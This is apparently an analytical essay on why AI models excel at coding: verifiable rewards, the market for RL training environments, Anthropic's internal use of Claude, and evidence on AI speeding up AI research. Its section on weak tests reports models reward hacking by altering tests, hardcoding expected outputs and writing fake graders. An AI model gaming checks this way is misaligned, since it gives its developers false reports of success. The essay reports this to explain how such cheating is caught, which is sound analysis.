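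Synthetic bugs may teach models less than real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that models trained on SWE-Gym, a set of about 2,400 real bugs, did slightly better than models trained on the much larger SWE-smith. The paper concludes that real data is inherently better, which supports its own method of collecting tasks. Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference between types of bug within their own collection. A model trained on reversed real fixes solved 9.2 per cent of a standard set of problems, compared with 8.6 per cent for one trained on mechanical edits, a difference within the margin of error.

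### Wei's and Karpathy's rule

In 2025, two AI researchers turned this experience with code into a general rule. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

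Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The calendar repair has most of these properties. Its tests only pass or fail each attempt, but the model's average score over many attempts still shows gradual improvement.

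Karpathy's *Verifiability* puts more emphasis on practice. A model needs to be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts quickly, and get an automatic reward. Earlier computers automated work that people could specify as exact rules, such as routine bookkeeping calculations, and Karpathy argues that AI automates work that people can verify. One of the essay's examples of a verifiable result is time spent watching videos. A program can measure that exactly, but the measurement doesn't show whether viewers were glad they watched, so work can be verifiable even if no one wants it done well.

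Wei's main evidence for the rule is weak. Wei says that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check, but also that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few popular hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the solved ones. A better test would compare tasks that are equally difficult for people and equally common in the training data but differ in how easily a program can score them.

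OpenAI's models provide better evidence. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from later training and the computing power behind it. Barber and Denain date the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. But programmers had been using GitHub Copilot since 2021, before o1, so automatic checking better explains how coding's lead grew than how it began.

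### Which parts of AI research have a score

Some parts of AI research can be scored automatically, for example by "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text. The table compares five parts of this research.

| Part of AI research | Automatic score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Running time, with the same output | Whether colleagues can maintain the code |
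| Changing the training method | Loss on unseen text | Whether the gain holds for larger models |
| Improving a particular skill | Benchmark result | Whether the benchmark measures anything useful |
| Explaining a surprising result | Success in predicting the next experiment | Whether the explanation holds elsewhere |
| Choosing a question | None at the time | Whether the answer will matter |

AI developers can already train models on the kinds of work at the top of the table. Barber and Denain mention an environment based on nanoGPT speedrunning, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Kourabi and Patel say that Google DeepMind is particularly interested in machine learning environments. Developers also build some research environments themselves, because they have the expertise and want to keep their priorities secret. Their purchases from outside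 companies therefore understate their total effort.

A coding task that can be scored automatically may still cost too much to use in training. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) projected that a coding task would soon use about $480 of computing power in each training run. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. Using the task five times would cost $2,400. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made training environments, so it benefits if developers decide that computing power is too valuable to spend on cheap ones.

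The same calculation shows why large experiments are poor tasks for a model to practice on. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour, and the model's task is to improve a training method. If scoring an attempt takes one hour on eight chips, scoring 64 attempts adds $1,536 to the $480. If it takes a day on 1,000 chips, scoring them adds $4.6 million. Two runs of the same method rarely end with exactly the same loss, so a small improvement may take several runs to detect, which raises the cost further.

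Some methods that help small models don't help large ones. A model trained only on cheap experiments might therefore become excellent at small-model speedruns but still be bad at choosing what to try in a run that costs $100 million.

Choosing a research question is harder to score than writing code, however much computing power a developer has. If a researcher asks why models lose track of long conversations, a useful answer might take a year and depend on colleagues, luck and a better idea halfway through. The question might also be worth asking even if the answer turns out to be dull. A developer could score a model's choices against past projects, but would only know the results of projects that someone chose to pursue.

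### Who buys training environments

The leading AI developers are the main buyers of environments. By January 2026, more than 35 companies sold them, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Anthropic bought from more than a dozen of them, while OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. Coding environments were in the highest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers were also acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they could use to build more tasks.

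Estimates of spending on RL environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be accurate, because Wing VC's covers sellers of coding and computer-use environments, while the larger one was a plan. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030.

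A firmer figure is the revenue of Mercor, a supplier that hires professionals to write training tasks and grade models' answers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays another report by The Information. AI developers were therefore paying this one company at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, though that covered evaluation and expert advice as well as environments. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

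Much of the newer money goes to work other than programming. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, at around $20,000 each, to teach agents to use a browser. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, describes a start-up that simulates whole jobs for agents to practise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models. To build one legal environment, lawyers from top firms first wrote up a scenario from a real project and listed all the messages and files it would involve (Sequoia Capital, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*).

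Mercor expects this to continue. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues that every job will need its own agents. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was explaining the company's plans for the money, but the purchases do show that AI developers are putting serious effort into office, legal and financial work. If AI remains much worse at those jobs than at coding, developers' neglect of them will become a less convincing explanation.

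### Weak tests and false successes

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward. If one of the two passing calendar repairs had cheated, it would have received the same advantage (+1.73) as the honest one. If the cheat also worked more reliably than a real repair, the model would use it more and more. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to such "reward hacking" the most important quality of an environment.

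Models have cheated in many ways, such as looking up the real fix in a later version of the project, changing the tests, or writing code that returns the expected answers without calculating them. Some agents that Chen and colleagues tested on building environments also cheated, by writing graders that searched the code for the text of the expected fix instead of running it. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate at building environments fell from 85 per cent to 78 per cent once Chen and colleagues excluded these false graders.

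Honest mistakes in the tests are harder to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests don't match the task description, so they can pass a wrong solution or reject a correct one. They built an AI judge to find poor tasks, but it agreed with human reviewers only 79 per cent of the time. Reflection used more extensive checks. One set of agents tried to pass software tests with incomplete solutions, and during training a separate model checked passing solutions for cheating. Reflection still had to update the checking model's instructions as the model being trained discovered new tricks.

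Even a sound test checks only what someone thought to include. Alperen Keles objects to treating verification as purely mechanical, and asks whether two people would ever write the same tests for one system. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are better engineered. This matters for AI research because a company's researchers have to build on the same code for years, and an agent trained only to pass tests could leave them with a working program that nobody can safely change.

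### Grading work that has no tests

Developers can also train models to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations, which have no tests to run. A second model grades the work using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. For a memo about a shop lease, the rubric might give points for calculating the total rent correctly and for noticing that the tenant can't leave before the fifth year, and deduct points for inventing a clause.

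Reflection used this method for tasks in finance, health care and other professional fields. Its grading model opened the finished files, checked calculations and sources, and scored each criterion separately. Submissions above a set threshold earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Training then works as it does for the calendar repair. Developers advertise improvements in PowerPoint and Excel work, which Kourabi and Patel attribute directly to additional reinforcement learning.

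A model that grades work is easier to fool than a well-written test. A memo may mention every point in the rubric and still give the client bad advice. Reflection checked for such cases by having one judge apply the rubric to a finished document while another decided whether the document achieved its real purpose. If they disagreed, the rubric probably had a gap. It also had a different family of models review its automatically generated tasks, in case the family that wrote them had missed its own mistakes. Reflection kept only about 42 per cent of the tasks.

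Rubrics work best when experts broadly agree on what good work looks like. Most lawyers would agree that a memo should give the correct rent. AI researchers disagree much more about which questions deserve a year of work, so a model trained on one researcher's rubric would mostly learn that researcher's taste. This could still be useful, since apprentices also learn from their supervisors' taste, but the model wouldn't learn when the researcher was wrong.

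### Whether effort can make work checkable

How easily a task can be checked depends partly on what people build for it. Wei points out that a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written an answer key, and a coding problem becomes easy to check once someone has written good tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that raised the success rate of automatic environment-building from 16.5 to 57.2 per cent, so that many more software projects of the same kind could serve as practice.

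Developers sometimes change a task to make it checkable. Reflection turned requests for scientific derivations into questions with short answers. For example, a student might want an explanation of how to derive a disk's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the disk is to spin. The training question requires only the formula. A program or another model can grade the formula much more reliably than the explanation, but the model being trained can now earn the reward with bad reasoning. Turning research into a series of speedruns has the same drawback.

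Coding has an advantage partly because its tests are cheap. Programmers wrote millions of them for their own purposes, and AI developers can reuse them for a few cents or dollars a task. If a lawyer paid $400 an hour spends ten hours writing a legal scenario and its grading rubric, that one task costs $4,000, not counting the mock files it needs. A rich company can pay for many such tasks, so the expense would delay the automation of legal work more than prevent it. Money helps much less when a result takes years to appear, as with an ambitious research programme.

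Better coding agents should narrow the difference in cost, because building environments for other jobs is largely programming. Reflection already uses an agent to write an office task, its reference documents and its rubric in a single session. The results still need checking. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce buggy imitation websites that are useless for training. But as agents get better at this work, coding's early lead will make it cheaper to train models for accounting and law.

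## What do AI companies gain from using their own models?

AI companies use their coding agents to build training environments, write experiments, review code and repair failed training runs. The people who do this work can also change how the company trains its next model. A law firm that uses AI may get faster at legal work, but it can't retrain the model.

### How Claude Code began

Anthropic first used Claude Code to speed up its own research, according to a February 2026 interview that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Around the beginning of 2025, Amodei had concluded that coding models could give an AI company a "nontrivial acceleration" of its research. Anthropic already had models that were good at coding, but its staff needed a program that let a model work on their files. He encouraged them to experiment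 without requiring any particular tool. Claude Code, which he thinks was originally called Claude CLI, spread quickly through the company.

Amodei took this as a sign that outsiders would want it too, because many hundreds of people at Anthropic were at least partly representative of its potential customers. He thinks this is why Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company. Its programmers could try a new coding agent right away. Although his background is in biology, Anthropic had none of the resources needed to develop or test drugs.

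In Amodei's account, the company wanted to speed up its research before it wanted to sell an agent. But he was looking back on a great commercial success and may have remembered its origins as tidier than they were. Even if he is right, internal use can't explain why coding first pulled ahead, because the models were already good at it before staff began using the tool. His dates also leave only a short time between the first internal use and the public preview in February 2025, so staff use could hardly have contributed much to training the model that the tool launched with.

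### From a crashed training job to a better model

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. An episode like this can help an AI company in four ways.

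An engineer who uses the company's agent can tell the colleagues who build it what went wrong, and they can fix it quickly. Amodei says Anthropic's programmers use Claude Code every day and give fast feedback. When Patel suggested that the company builds their wishes into the next model, Amodei called that "one version of it" and pointed to ordinary improvements in the product as another. He added that staff feedback mattered more in the early days, before millions of other people used the tool. It is therefore well documented that staff feedback improves the product, but there is little documentation of how much it changes the models.

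The session also leaves a record of the commands, mistakes and eventual solution, which the company could turn into a test or a training task. To make tests from such records, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session had ended then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether sessions succeeded without the user having to correct anything.

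Reinforcement learning also needs a judgement of success or failure, so Anthropic could easily use these sessions for training. But it presents them only as ways of measuring its models, and any claim that it trains on them is a guess. Google reportedly trains on its own code, which makes the guess more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because staff sessions also contain half-finished ideas and private conversations.

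A third gain is speed. The crashed jobs restarted days earlier, so the researchers waiting for them got their results sooner. Single cases like this are easy to find, but the effect on a whole company is much harder to measure.

The fourth is expertise in judging the model's work. An experienced engineer can tell whether Claude has fixed a bug or merely hidden it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study based on surveys, interviews and usage data, quotes a security engineer who found one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague. Someone with less experience might have accepted it. AI companies already employ thousands of people who can recognise such mistakes in code, whereas they have to hire lawyers to recognise them in contracts. This presumably helps the companies write better tests and training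 tasks, though nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### Anthropic's measures of its own speed

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes experimental code and short scripts.

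The higher figure has been disputed. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and later said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed in autumn 2025, putting the company-wide share of merged code nearer 50 per cent, with a minority of teams at 90 per cent. It also argued that the share of code is a poor measure of productivity, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value and employees at an AI company may use the product as much as they can to learn how it behaves. Amodei told Patel that 90 per cent of lines was "a very weak criterion" and very different from 90 per cent of a software engineer's tasks.

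The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Employees' estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing.

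A newer measure counts tasks instead of lines. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of the research and development on Anthropic's models, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In about 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction. The two categories must overlap, since they add up to more than 100 per cent. Neither figure measures how important the tasks were, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the most important decisions.

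### Why a fourfold gain can shrink

These numbers look inconsistent partly because they measure different parts of the work. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. The whole job then goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law in symbols. If half the work goes four times as fast, the whole goes 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6 times as fast.

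| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast | It takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10 |

The formula can reconcile two estimates from Anthropic. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. A month later, the company's researchers estimated that their own output had quadrupled. Both could be right if the work that went four times as fast made up only about a fifth of what determines the company's pace. The rest would include waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run.

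The eightfold rise in code is harder to explain in this way. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, argues that if other work strictly limits how much code engineers produce, and that work takes half of their time, faster coding can at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would once have skipped, or write code instead of doing something else. For instance, they might build three versions of a feature where they would previously have discussed which one to build.

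Anthropic has used Claude for work that people would have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value by asking about both in a survey of AI use. People may report a large gain in speed because they have switched to tasks that AI does quickly, even if those tasks matter less.

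Google's AlphaEvolve is a simpler case, because a program can measure the whole effect. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to code, scores each version automatically, and bases further proposals on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, a basic calculation in training Gemini, which made that calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

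The two percentages imply that the calculation took only about a twentieth of the training time, so making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 per cent. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate savings of 1 per cent. But Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve also saved researchers' time, cutting this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. The loop worked without feedback from staff or records of their sessions, because the running time served as an automatic score.

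### Trials with outside developers

Randomised trials avoid some of the problems with self-reports. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust estimates like those from Anthropic's staff.

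The result is out of date, however. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new participants took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger than these estimates.

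By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them unaided. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helped with most. Time measurements were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked.

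In the same month as the second trial began, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude for 59 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive on average. The difference from the first trial may be partly real, because Anthropic's staff could choose which tasks to give Claude, and they tended to pick ones that were easy to check or didn't require much knowledge of a particular codebase. In the first trial, developers were told at random when they could use AI, and they were working on projects they knew very well. But more than half of Anthropic's respondents said that they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Respondents also estimated that 27 per cent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, so some of the gain was extra work.

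### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. METR looked mainly at how quickly the models were improving, so the estimate doesn't depend on how productive anyone felt. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

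The public evidence comes mostly from an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may look too slow in the company's own data, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

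METR is more cautious about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for developers to train for. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

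Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. The stated reason was that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the cause. One reason to trust it is that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

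Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated how much AI speeds up its research. In August 2026 it said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings make the figures harder to dismiss as advertising, although Anthropic chose what METR could publish.

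### Chips, reviewers and rivals

A company that doubles its overall pace must have sped up its researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress if computing power grows at its usual rate. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates an increase of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes METR's doubling, and the staff may have overestimated their gain.

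More chips would reduce the labour that the calculation requires. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would want to give them more computing power for experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. In Tadepalli's model, progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed supply of chips, progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times as much labour. If the company also doubles its chips, it needs only three times as much labour. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out more chips for experiments. Anthropic's public figures don't separate those from its other chips.

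Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, and they compete with experiments and paying customers for computing power. AI's help may therefore be worth most to the companies that can afford the most chips, and its effect could slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

People also have to check the code that agents write, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a bottleneck. A team that used to spend a tenth of its time reading proposed changes would spend 80 per cent of its time on them if it received eight times as much code and still read every line at the old speed. Anthropic now has Claude review every change before it is merged, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, which leaves two-thirds for people to find. Staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than they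 can pursue, and choosing among them depends on research judgement, which is harder to automate than code review.

Patel pointed out to Amodei that the leading AI companies kept changing places, whereas the developer of the best coding model should pull steadily ahead if using its own models helped so much. Amodei replied that a 5 per cent gain had been too small to notice and that the advantage was only starting to grow. He also admitted that Anthropic couldn't fully prevent competitors from using its models. A competitor that pays to use Claude gets much of the speedup, but not Anthropic's records or access to its unreleased models.

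These gains still go mainly to AI research and programming, because most of the relevant staff do that work. Anthropic, which had about 2,500 employees in early 2026, also has accountants, lawyers and recruiters, and their use of Cowork could improve its models at office work in the same way. But a programmer who notices a bad repair can quickly write a test for it, while an accountant who notices that Claude has recorded a payment in the wrong month usually has to explain the mistake to someone who can build the test.

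## Is being good at coding the same as being good at AI research?

An AI that writes excellent code might still be bad at most of AI research, which also involves choosing experiments, deciding whether a result is real and picking problems worth a year's work. But by late 2026, the best models chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when a program could quickly score each attempt. They did worse when they had to work out for themselves what a good result would look like.

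### Writing and speeding up code

Models have made their largest gains at speeding up existing code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

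The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real gain in training speed. Engineers have usually optimised the code behind a commercial model already, so there is much less left to improve. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative, because they did the same task. The newer one, less than a year later, achieved about 17 times the speed-up of the older one.

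Models have also become good at repeating other people's research. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

Everyday engineering has changed too. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

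In the speed test and CORE-Bench, a person chose the goal and how to measure it, so a very good programmer with no research ideas could do well on both tests.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experimental judgement without testing coding ability. It splits each research project between two agents. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, reads a report of what happened and decides what to try next, but can't run experiments itself. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for every model and human competitor.

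The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip. The human competitors were 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models.

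The main score is a multiplier that measures how much computing time a researcher saves. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a result and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 each on average, while experts' attempts cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

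The same agent did all the coding, so the newer models' better programming can't directly explain this rise. The newer models had become better at designing experiments and learning from the results, which is good evidence that AI's progress in research goes beyond coding. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that these skills may be a by-product of general improvement, because developers may not yet be training for them directly.

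The models gained more in speed than in the quality of their final results. Once a model passes the expert's best score, scoring higher doesn't raise its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results regardless of computing time, and that measure doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. A company using these models might therefore reach the same results sooner on the same hardware, but the results might not be much better.

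The experts were also more careful about luck. The strongest human competitors used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs of the same method, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A model that mistakes luck for progress can waste days building on a false result.

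Models were also slow to improve at predicting results, which matters because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the trials. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the previous score and the limit that random variation puts on accuracy. If the trend continues, models won't close 90 per cent of the gap until about October 2030.

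None of the models invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and it found none with a component missing from the published literature. By this standard, the human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72 per cent of their submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent modified a known component. The tasks may simply reward skilful combination of known methods, in which case they can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

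### When nobody supplies the score

In most AI research, the researcher isn't given a reliable measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four of their tasks by hiding the scores and how they were calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring visible, so the models might have compared better with experts who also had to work without it.

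Both models responded to the missing score by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 therefore made up for the missing score better, though it still lost about half of its efficiency.

METR gave models a harder version of this problem by asking them to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result would mean more with a human comparison, because METR's researchers might also reject most of one another's ideas. But an AI that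 can't design a useful test will struggle to direct research, since a research team needs a way to tell whether its methods are working.

Such weaknesses are also difficult to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An automatically scored benchmark is easy to run on every new model, whereas a test of judgement takes up experts' time.

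### Anthropic's 129 detours

Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. A Claude model acting as judge rated Opus 4.5's next step better than the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases. For Mythos Preview, released about five months later, the figure was 64 per cent. With a sample this small, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points.

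These results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The judge also knew that the researcher's direction had failed, but could only guess where the model's direction would have led. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

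The two sets can be combined in a rough calculation. If a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time. This exceeds one half only if *d* is above about 0.68. A researcher would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments before it became better always to follow the model. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher could tell when to listen to it.

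### A project that worked on small models

Anthropic also gave Claude agents an entire research project, the April 2026 trial on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of a performance gap they recovered. Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly on its own, and the strong model answers 80 per cent correctly after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent using only the weak model's supervision recovers half of the gap.

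Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the real gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. In the invented example, those results would be scores of about 65 and 79 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the trial doesn't show that they were better researchers hour for hour. But their computing cost about $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour, and a company can run many agents at once far more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

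A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found a method that works only on small models, which would be of limited use to a company that sells large ones. Human researchers have the same problem with small experiments, and nobody has reported whether the two people's method would have transferred any better. Even so, the 97 per cent figure may overstate how much of the research problem the agents solved.

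### OpenAI's results, task by task

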